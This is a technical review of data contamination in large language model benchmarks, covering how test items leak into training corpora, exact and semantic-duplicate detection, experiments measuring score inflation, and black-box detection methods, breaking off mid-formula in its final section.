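Test items often change before they end up in training data. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) classifies these changes. A corpus may contain only part of a test set, or the items may be scattered among unrelated documents. An item may be paraphrased, gain extra context, or lose some of its text, such as the wrong options of a multiple-choice question. Palavalli and colleagues do not generally count questions without answers as contamination, although they expect that training on them can raise scores too.

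Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025) report in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* that training on translated test sets can also raise a model's scores on the English originals, and that existing detection methods miss this. They add that people can expose test items by using them in conversations with a released model.

Developers also use language models to write training data, often by rephrasing existing text on a large scale. If the source text includes a test item, rephrasing can turn an exact copy that a filter would find into paraphrases that it would miss. A possible example in the post-training data of Olmo 3 restates a problem from Codeforces, a programming competition site, in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. The solution ends by offering a fuller version on request, so a language model probably wrote it.

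### Searching for exact copies

When the corpus is open, researchers usually look for n-gram overlap, a run of n consecutive words or tokens that a test item shares with a training document. GPT-3's developers used runs of 13, and GPT-4's developers used runs of 50 characters. Short runs produce false alarms because unrelated texts share many common phrases, while long runs miss copies with small changes. Llama 2's developers therefore allowed a limited number of mismatches within a run.

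Developers have no agreed standard for removing test data from training data. Spiesberger and colleagues compared the decontamination methods described in nine model reports and found n-gram lengths from 10, for DeepSeek-R1, to 20, for Claude Opus 4.5. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a method based on meaning, and it gave no details.

Rereading a whole corpus for every phrase would take far too long, so Xu and colleagues built an index of 46 terabytes of text. The method sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The two entries that begin with "ana" are next to each other. All occurrences of any phrase are grouped in the same way, so a program can count them by finding where the group begins and ends. The index stores this information in compressed form and takes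 up 44% as much space as the corpus.

To measure overlap, Xu and colleagues cut each test question into pieces of 50 characters, starting a new piece at every word, and calculate the share η (eta) that occurs somewhere in the corpus:

η = pieces found in the corpus / all pieces

An item counts as "clean" if η is below 20%, "dirty" if it is 80% or more, and "suspicious" in between. The search is exact, so even a different capital letter prevents a match.

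### One test item and four training texts

Suppose that a test contains this invented item: "Write a function that returns the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any stretch of a binary string." It has 19 words, and therefore seven runs of 13 words and ten pieces of 50 characters. Suppose also that the corpus contains only one of the following texts:

| Training text | Shared run of 13 words? | 50-character pieces found | Embedding search and judge |
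|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | yes | 10 of 10 (dirty) | should find it |
| The same sentence with "excess" instead of "surplus" | no | 2 of 10 (suspicious) | should find it |
| "Given a string made of 0s and 1s, find the segment where the zeros outnumber the ones by the most and return that difference." | no | 0 of 10 (clean) | should usually find it |
| "Given a list of daily profits and losses, find the run of consecutive days with the highest total." | no | 0 of 10 (clean) | may find it |

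If one word near the middle is changed, the 13-word rule finds no match, because all seven 13-word runs contain that word. A 50-character rule still finds a match in the second text if it counts spaces. If it doesn't, the longest unchanged piece has 42 characters, so this rule also finds no match.

The last column refers to a method that compares meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two texts, their cosine similarity is

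cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. A program finds the training texts with the highest similarity to the test item, and a language model then judges whether each one is really a duplicate. The paraphrase should rank high in such a search.

The problem about profits is harder to find because it shares neither words nor subject with the test item, but the same method solves both. If we write +1 for every zero and −1 for every one, the string 110001 becomes −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1. The largest sum of consecutive numbers is 3, which is also the largest surplus of zeros over ones in any stretch of the string. Someone who can solve the profit problem needs only this translation to solve the test item. The example follows a real pair that Spiesberger and colleagues found. The training example asked for the largest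 sum of consecutive numbers, and the test item, from a set of short Python exercises called MBPP, asked about zeros and ones.

### Exact copies on the web

Xu and colleagues publish contamination rates for 24 benchmarks on a web page, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. It covers several corpora, including DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection from about a decade of web crawls, and six separate crawls from 2025 by Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. These are some of the percentages of dirty items:

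| Benchmark | DCLM-baseline | Lowest of six 2025 crawls | Highest of six 2025 crawls | Newest crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 40.1% | 1.5% | 33.0% | 8.5% |
| MMLU | 28.4% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 9.2% |
| GSM8K | 0.4% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 7.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 40.0% | 13.3% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| MBPP | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

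The rates for GSM8K in three successive crawls were 0.7%, 74.2% and 7.3%. The monitor lists no cause, but in an earlier crawl, most of GSM8K's dirty items came from the single dataset with deliberate mistakes. A crawl's rate probably depends heavily on whether it includes one or two particular pages. The rate for MGSM, a multilingual test made from GSM8K problems, rose and fell in the same three crawls. A developer who combined all six crawls without filtering would have at least 74.2% of the GSM8K items that the monitor checks.

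The amount of contamination found also depends on the threshold. None of the 1,000 HellaSwag items that Xu and colleagues checked against DCLM-baseline were dirty, but 341 were suspicious. This may be because HellaSwag took some of its text from WikiHow, so parts of an item can appear on the web without the complete question.

A page that matches a dirty item does not always contain the answer. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching page contained. In the first 2025 crawl, 58% appeared with the answer in the same form as in the benchmark, 6.2% with the answer reworded, and 30.2% without the answer. Another 3% were false matches. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% appeared with the answer in its original form.

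These rates describe text that a developer could have used, before any decontamination, not the training data of a particular model. The same is true of estimates from web searches. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged 13.8%, which is close to the monitor's rates for recent crawls. They also report 66.7% for philosophy, but that is six of only nine questions, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 88%.

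### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates and found at least one for every MBPP problem, even though the monitor shows almost no contamination for MBPP. They count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

They searched all the post-training data of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning, and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. For each test item, they used an embedding search to find the 100 closest matches in each of five datasets, and a language model to judge whether each was a semantic duplicate. They then used a stronger model to check the pairs that the first had accepted. Of the 468 problems in their Codeforces test set, 75.9% had at least one semantic duplicate, and easier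 problems were more likely to have one.

In 63.2% of the duplicate Codeforces pairs and 42.9% of the duplicate MBPP pairs, the two problems looked different but were solved by the same algorithm. In 22.6% of the MBPP pairs, the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. The wording was nearly the same in 15.3% of the Codeforces pairs but only 2.2% of the MBPP pairs. The rest included ordinary paraphrases and versions in other human or programming languages.

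Spiesberger and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates they had found by hand. This is convincing for MBPP, where the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. The Codeforces figure is less certain. The two judges accepted 1,150 of about 234,000 pairs (up to 500 per problem), or about one in 200, so wrongly accepting even a very small share of pairs could account for many of the problems with "at least one" duplicate. The researchers checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled themselves, too few to measure such a small error rate. When only the closest match for each Codeforces problem is counted, 28.4% of the problems have a duplicate.

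It is also debatable whether all of these duplicates should count as contamination. One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function in another programming language. Almost any large collection of code will contain something similar, and a programmer who had studied from textbooks would have seen it too. The function is also wrong. It uses the whole-number division 4/3, which gives 1 in C-family languages, so it returns three quarters of the correct volume. The judge compared only the tasks, not their solutions. For Codeforces, it could accept a training problem that supplied the key insight for the test problem, which is looser than the definition.

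Ordinary decontamination removes very few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' methods and applied them to the pairs they had found:

| Method | Codeforces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared run of 13 words or tokens (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
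| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The filters probably work better on raw text than these numbers indicate, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which may have removed the duplicates that were easiest to find. But a stricter version of the same filter would not find most of the remaining pairs, because the filters match wording and these pairs have little wording in common.

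### Half a test set in one training file

The study also found unexpected exact copies. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles that ask, for example, who lives in which house and what they drink. At least 49.5% of these puzzles appeared word for word in the dataset for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning. For puzzles with grids of 4×4 or larger, the share was 70% or more.

This dataset is only 483 megabytes, compared with about six terabytes for the main pretraining corpus, but a post-training set this small can still affect test scores. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first step of post-training, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the test puzzles in the data for the second step, and attribute the gain from that step to better general reasoning. They think the final 4.5 percentage points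 probably came from training on the test puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

### Shallow generalisation

To test whether duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks into a "seen" half and an "unseen" half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of the seen half, with worked reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items from both halves and on a control, a different benchmark meant to need similar skills.

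One benchmark was MuSR, a set of reasoning problems written as long stories. The study used only its 250 murder mysteries, which a program generates from logical outlines, so new stories with the same logic are easy to produce. MuSR's control was TrueDetective, ZebraLogic's was the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and MBPP's was HumanEval, another set of programming exercises.

| Benchmark | Training material | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
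|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | 66.0% overall | – | 28.3% |
| MuSR | exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates, most altered | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | none | 36.9% overall | – | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | paraphrases | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | none | 46.4% overall | – | 55.3% |
| MBPP | exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
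| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on either exact or semantic duplicates raised scores by more than 20 percentage points on both halves, while the control hardly changed. Training on duplicates of some items improves performance on the rest of the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks, a pattern Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation.

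The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. On ZebraLogic, paraphrases made little difference, and one combination of shuffling the clues, changing the categories and paraphrasing lowered the score by more than 8 points on both halves. These results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points, but this could be chance, since the two scores each have a standard error of 3.4 points. The control rose by 11.7 points, which suggests that the model had become better at programming exercises in general.

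The researchers also fine-tuned the model on texts that were close to the test items in the embedding search but were not duplicates. This gave no substantial improvement on MuSR or MBPP and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. They conclude that similarity of topic does not explain the gains. The comparison is weak for MuSR because Olmo 3's data contained nothing resembling its mysteries, and even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4.

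The gain on MuSR's unseen half need not involve any memory of test items. For a mystery in that half, duplicates of mysteries in the seen half are just new examples of the same kind of task. The unseen score is therefore close to what an i.i.d. test would show after ordinary training, and the model has really learned to solve these mysteries. It would be a mistake, though, to interpret the higher score as better reasoning in general. Palavalli and colleagues found something similar in an older model, GPT-2 Large. Further pretraining on examples from the same source often helped it as much as training on the test data itself.

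### A more realistic amount

The first experiments used training sets made up entirely of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues then tried to match the amount in real training data. For MBPP, the judge accepted about 40% of a sample from the closest 0.1% of training texts, which gives

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

or about four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 training examples. They applied this rate to MuSR, because its absence from Olmo 3's post-training data allowed them to control the number of duplicates. The clean training set had 10,000 ordinary examples. In the contaminated sets, duplicates of the 125 seen mysteries, four of each, replaced 500 of these examples. The table gives the scores after ten passes through the data:

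| Base model | Half | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised the unseen score by 10 to 11 points in all three models. With exact duplicates, the Qwen models memorised the seen half almost perfectly, which left a large gap between the halves. With semantic duplicates the gap was only 3 to 7 points, so comparing the two halves would give much weaker evidence of contamination.

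The result for Olmo 3 is the weakest of the three. After five passes, its clean and contaminated versions scored about the same on unseen items, and part of the later difference arose because the clean version got worse. The amount of duplication is also only partly realistic. The experiment took the rate for each item from MBPP, but the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment also duplicated all 125 mysteries at once, so they made up 5% of the training set.

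Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would score about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show a moderate improvement. ARC-Challenge asks about science, and a model could get better at logic puzzles of every kind without improving on it. If the controls missed real progress, the generalisation was less shallow than it seemed. The first set of experiments also used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and duplicates may have different effects in the much longer pretraining of a leading model.

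### What closed corpora hide

Outsiders could find the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's training data only because the Allen Institute for AI published that data. Spiesberger and colleagues warn readers not to assume that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, because that would be unfair and would discourage other developers from publishing their data. They suspect that leading companies' corpora contain more semantic duplicates, because these corpora are larger and probably include more rephrased text. But the companies may also filter their data in ways they have not described, and outsiders without access to that data cannot tell whether Olmo 3 is more or less contaminated than average.

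## How much does exposure to test data raise a score?

A model may have met a test item once among trillions of tokens and retained nothing, or often enough to know the answer by heart. Whether a model saw an item is therefore a different question from how much seeing it changed the score. A simple estimate connects the two:

inflation = s × g

Here s is the share of test items that the model saw in training, and g is the average gain in accuracy on those items. If a model saw 30% of the items and gained 20 percentage points on them, its total score rose by 0.30 × 20, or 6 points.

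The gain depends partly on how well the model would have done anyway. Suppose it recalls the answer to an exposed item with probability r, and otherwise solves the item with its usual accuracy a. Its accuracy on exposed items is then r + (1 − r)a, which makes the gain

g = r(1 − a)

With perfect recall, a model gains 20 points on items it would otherwise solve 80% of the time, but 70 points on items it would otherwise solve 30% of the time. The same leak can therefore inflate the score on a hard test much more than on an easy one. The estimate s × g also assumes that seeing one item does not help with others. When it does help, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with semantic duplicates, the inflation is larger than the estimate.

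Anyone with access to the corpus can estimate s, but estimating g is harder because it requires knowing what the same model would have scored without the exposure.

### Comparing flagged and unflagged items

The cheapest approach is to compare a model's scores on items that do and do not overlap with its training data. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, developed a version of this called ConTAM, which judges a measure of overlap by whether models do better on the items it flags. They define the estimated performance gain as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the unflagged, or "clean", items. This is the same as

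estimated gain = s × (accuracy on flagged items − accuracy on clean items)

Suppose a measure flags 300 of 1,000 items, and a model solves 80% of those and 60% of the rest. Its total score is 66%, and the estimated gain is 6 points.

Singh and colleagues compared four measures of contamination on 13 benchmarks, using four Llama 1 models and three Pythia models. Each measure gives every item a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of its tokens that also occur in matching runs in the training corpus. Their method, ConTAM, flags items using the threshold at which the estimated gain from contamination is largest relative to its standard error. The most reliable measure counted only the longest matching run, and it showed significant gains on ten of the benchmarks. When matches had to be longer than eight tokens, or occur more than once in the corpus, the measures missed items on which models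 did better.

For the largest Llama model, with 65 billion parameters, the estimated gains were 18% on the programming test HumanEval and 25% on BIG-Bench Hard. Singh and colleagues conclude that many developers had underestimated the effect of contamination because they measured overlap badly. But on two commonsense tests, COPA and SIQA, the measures flagged up to about half of the items, and there was no significant gain.

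Flagged items may be easier for reasons unrelated to exposure. People are more likely to quote a question about a well-known fact, and the same fact will appear in many other documents. If the model in the example would have solved 75% of the flagged items without exposure, then exposure added 5 points on those items and 1.5 points to the total, but the estimated gain is still 6 points. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method is correlational and that a search through unsuitable measures could favour those that pick out easy items.

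Choosing the threshold that shows the clearest difference adds to this problem, because part of that difference may be due to chance. Some of the chosen thresholds were also very low. For the largest Llama model on BIG-Bench Hard, an item could count as contaminated if its longest match covered just over 5% of its tokens, or about ten tokens in an item of 200. Such a short match will rarely reveal the answer. The flagged items may have come more often from the easier of BIG-Bench Hard's 23 tasks.

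One published example shows how hard it is to tell whether exposure helped a model. A GSM8K problem involves 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles, and the closest match in the corpus has 84 cars and 73 motorcycles. The two larger Llama models solved the problem and the two smaller ones did not. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped, but larger models are also better at arithmetic.

### Memorising an item and exploiting it

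Researchers can avoid these uncertainties by putting test items into the training data themselves. In *Data contamination: From memorization to exploitation*, an early experiment of this kind, Magar and Schwartz (2022) distinguished memorising test data from exploiting it. If a model can complete a film review it saw in training but has not become any better at saying whether the review is favourable, it has memorised the item without exploiting it. In their models, which had only 110 million and 345 million parameters, contamination inflated scores more when it came later in training.

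In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) studied how the effect of exposure to test data changes as models and training sets grow. They combined questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and removed near-duplicates, so that training on one question would not reveal the answer to another. For example, a long ARC-Easy question about a toy boat and a short MMLU question both had the answer that waves transfer energy. They then divided the questions into groups, kept one group of 10,000 out of the training data, and inserted the others at random positions, between 4 and 144 times each.

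One series of models followed the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. These are the accuracies for that series:

| Parameters | Not in training data | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

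Even four copies of the test data raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 points. The effect shrank with more training data. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended number of tokens, but at 15 times the recommended number, the difference was within the margin of error.

To see whether models forget test items, Bordt and colleagues inserted them only during an early part of training. After training on another five times the recommended amount of new text, the smallest model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. But when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it kept some of its advantage on the questions it had seen.

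They also tested OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, by inserting four copies each of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared over the first 13% of the remaining training. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge.

Part of the forgetting comes from weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of an earlier update shrinks by a factor of (1 − γλ) per step. With γ = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and 100,000 further steps, this leaves

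(1 − 0.00003)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

or 5% of the original contribution. In the experiments, models forgot test items even faster than this. Bordt and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%. These estimates are less certain than the experiments, because an early update also influences all the later ones.

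Forgetting offers little protection against test items that appear near the end of training. Developers often add instructions and worked problems at that stage, as the Olmo team did, and too little new text may follow for the model to forget any test items among them. The experiments also used only exact copies of test items, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

### Exposure in translation

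Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran a similar experiment on translation. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. Before training, they searched this corpus for their test sentences and removed the roughly 10% of test examples they found there. They then made contaminated versions by resuming training from a checkpoint with some test sentences in the data, while the original model continued without them.

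When the training data contained both the original test sentences and their translations, scores rose by up to 30 BLEU points for the larger model and about 9 for the smaller one. Including only the originals or only the translations made little consistent difference. Because good translations are also useful training material, Kocyigit and colleagues checked whether the models had improved at translation generally by testing them on sentences from the following year's translation competition. Scores rose by up to 26 points more on the contaminated test than on the new one, so most of the largest gains did not carry over to new sentences.

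The effect also depended on when the model saw the test data. In translation from German, early exposure to 100 copies initially raised the score by about 70 BLEU points, but the gain fell to about 40 after roughly 100,000 more training steps. Later exposure raised the final score more, and exposure spread across training raised it most. Bordt and colleagues also found that spaced repetition had the strongest effect. This is worrying because developers usually shuffle their pretraining data, which spreads copies of a test item across training.

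A model also needs some existing ability to benefit from the test data it sees. Kocyigit and colleagues included test sentences in Yoruba, Wolof and Acehnese, languages they had not intentionally put in the rest of the training data. Even after training on 100 copies of these sentences, the larger model scored below 2 BLEU points in these languages. They ran each condition only once, so they rely on averages across languages, not individual results.

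### When the model must write out a solution

In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to pick the right option, but many current tests require it to write a long answer. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied one such test, MATH, in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data that contained up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set.

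Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test problems solved hardly any more of them than uncontaminated models did. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to almost the maximum. But when the experimenters reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to nearly zero, so the models had memorised particular texts without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere.

A single copy did have an effect on the models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Schaeffer and colleagues described how the loss L on the test solutions falls as the computation C used in pretraining grows:

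L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

E is the loss that would remain after unlimited computation, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the results. With a single copy of the test in their training data, almost all the models had a lower loss than the estimated E for clean data. If the formula is right, no amount of training on the clean corpus could bring the loss that low, but this is a bold extrapolation from five small models. The models with one copy also solved almost no problems, so they had memorised something about the test but could not use it.

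Schaeffer and colleagues then examined four ways in which the advantage can shrink:

- **Further pretraining.** Training on more new text reduced the effect, as it had for Bordt and colleagues.
- **Fine-tuning.** Training on MATH's separate set of practice problems lowered the loss on the test for models that had seen it fewer than ten times, but raised it for models that had seen it more often. The contaminated models seem to have forgotten some of the test solutions while learning to solve new problems.
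- **Temperature.** This setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models with little contamination, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.
- **Solution length.** For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change in temperature cost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

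Length and temperature matter because a model reciting a memorized solution can deviate from it at any token, and these small chances of error add up, as in the earlier example of the cup swaps. A model that can work out the solution itself can recover from an unusual choice of words, but these small models could not.

### Why leakage can seem both powerful and harmless

These studies appear to disagree, since four copies added 15 points in one experiment and 144 copies added nothing in another. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Contamination Paradox*, propose that memorisation depends on a model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and on its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss. They measure the "dose" of contamination as the share of benchmark tokens in the training data:

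dose = copies × tokens in the test set / tokens in the training data

The MATH test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies contain 140 million. The 344-million-parameter model in the MATH experiment trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, so the copies amount to about 2% of its training data. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, like the one for Olmo 3, they would make up only 0.0024%. Memorising the test can noticeably reduce the 344-million-parameter model's loss, but it would have almost no effect on the loss of a model trained on the larger corpus.

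This explains why more new text weakens the effect of contamination, and why larger models often benefit more from the same data. It also fits the translation results, where both models had the same exposure to test data but the larger one gained more.

Dose and model size do not fully explain how much exposure raises a score. The second-smallest model in the multiple-choice experiments and the largest in the MATH experiments were almost the same size, and both trained on about 7 billion tokens. Four copies of the multiple-choice questions, at most about 2 million tokens, raised the first model's accuracy by 11 points. Ten copies of MATH, about 14 million tokens, had almost no effect on the second model's accuracy. This is probably because a slight preference for the right option is enough to answer a multiple-choice question, while a MATH problem requires an entire solution.

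The formula also doesn't include when the exposure happens. A test set that is a negligible share of pretraining data can be a large share of a small post-training dataset, which comes last in training. For a leading model, a few copies in post-training may therefore matter more than the total number of copies in pretraining.

### LeakScale

In most of these experiments, a correct answer could come from memory or from ability. *LeakScale* (Divyansh Singh, 2026) separates the two by using tasks whose answers nobody can work out from the task alone. One task might ask for a Python function that returns all records above a threshold, and list 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the possible thresholds. The task also shows an arbitrary key, which a private registry links to the correct value. A model that has not seen the registry entry can only guess.

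The model only chooses one of four values, which a program inserts into otherwise finished code. Before the experiment, Singh ran the code with each value on hidden test data and kept only the tasks where one value always gave the right result and each of the other three failed at least a quarter of the time. This left 2,048 tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL.

Singh then fine-tuned two adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, for each combination of model and programming language. Adapter A learned the registry entries for one half of the tasks, and adapter B learned those for the other half. Both also trained on the same general material. Every task therefore has one adapter that saw its entry and one that did not, and the effect of exposure is the average difference between them:

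τ = average over tasks of (accuracy with the exposed adapter − accuracy with the other adapter)

Suppose adapter A has seen the entry for one task and gets it right in 7 of 16 attempts, while adapter B, which has not seen it, gets it right in 4. The difference is 3/16, or about 19 percentage points. Suppose adapter B has seen the entry for a second task, and both adapters get that task right in 4 of 16 attempts. The difference is 0, and the average over the two tasks is about 9 percentage points. Because each comparison is within a single task, it doesn't matter if some tasks are easier than others. Comparing two adapters also avoids mistaking a general effect of fine-tuning for an effect of exposure.

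The experiment used Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, with 16 attempts per task and adapter. Singh also tested a paraphrase of each task and a version with a changed structure, for example with different names for the database's tables and columns:

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain on paraphrase | Gain with changed structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
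| Mistral, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

The gains are in percentage points, and all twelve 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four values. This is strong evidence that the registry entries caused the gains.

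The gains on paraphrased LeakScale tasks are compatible with the MATH experiment, where rewording removed the whole advantage, because a LeakScale paraphrase keeps the key and the four values, which are all the model needs to recall the answer. Half of the training examples about the registry also contained only the key and the values, so the models were trained to answer without relying on the task's wording. The result shows that models can still recall a memorised fact after rewording, but it doesn't show that they can do so with a memorised solution. Even so, equal scores on original and paraphrased items may not mean that a test is clean. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it found no advantage for the original wording in models fine-tuned on a paraphrased test.

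These results are better evidence that the gains exist than of how large they are. Singh repeated each training example 32 times but multiplied the adapters' contribution by factors between 0.28 and 0.44, and other settings would probably produce different gains. Gemma ran at a much higher temperature for SQL than for Python, so its two results are not directly comparable. Singh trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks in each combination, so the confidence intervals do not include any variation between training runs.

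LeakScale also measures exposure during fine-tuning, the last stage of training. Registry entries made up between 8% and 19% of the fine-tuning examples, a far larger share than any test set is likely to make up of a pretraining corpus.

LeakScale also differs from most benchmarks because a model cannot work out the answers and can only recall or guess them. Since guessing gets 25% of the items right, the gains correspond to recalling about 4% to 14% of the answers. A model that recalled 14% of the answers on an ordinary test, where it already solves 80% of the items, would gain only 0.14 × 20, or 2.8 points, on the exposed items. If 30% of the items were exposed, its total score would rise by about 0.8 points. This assumes that models recall answers just as often when they could also work them out, which LeakScale cannot test.

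## Can contamination be detected when the training data are hidden?

Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders can only look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. The model may assign unusually high probability to the test text, assign higher probability to the test items in their published order than in other orders, score higher on the test than on equivalent new questions, or reproduce test items that were not in its prompt. All of these signs can have causes other than contamination, and a contaminated model may show none of them.

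### Unusually predictable text

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it. Training on a text raises the probabilities of its tokens, so a high probability for a test item suggests that the model was trained on it. However, plain and repetitive text gets high probabilities even when it was not in the training data.

Shi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with Min-K% Prob, which they introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023). An unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while in a memorised text even the unusual words become fairly predictable. The method therefore takes only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, for example 20%, and averages their log-probabilities:

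Min-K%(x) = (1/|E|) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in E

Here E is the set of least likely tokens and |E| is the number of tokens in it. Suppose a text has ten tokens, and a model gives eight of them a probability of 0.5. If the other two have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, the score is −6.2. If the model has seen the text and gives those two tokens 0.05 and 0.1, the score is −2.6. The average over all ten tokens would change much less, from −1.8 to −1.1.

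A successor, Min-K%++, compares each token's log-probability with the average log-probability of all the tokens the model could have chosen at that position. Another approach divides the text's total log-probability by the text's size after zlib compression to adjust for repetitive text, which compresses well.

Researchers often measure a detector's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen text from the training data a higher score than a randomly chosen text that wasn't in it. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on 11 base models with known training data, scoring whole datasets instead of single texts. Min-K% reached 59.9%, hardly better than the 58.5% for the plain average probability, and zlib reached 75.9%.

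Such tests can also make a detector look better than it is. Experimenters often use older texts as the seen examples and texts from after the model's training as the unseen ones. The two groups then also differ in subject and style, and Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2025) showed that programs can often tell them apart without using the model. An auditor who compares an old benchmark with new questions can wrongly find contamination for the same reason.

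### A preference for the published order

Benchmark files list their items in a fixed order, which usually has no meaning. A model that has never seen the file should have no reason to prefer that order, but a model that trained on the whole file may have learned which item follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test. They join the items into one long text, record the probability that the model gives it, then shuffle the items m times and do the same for each shuffled version. If b of the shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, then

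p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

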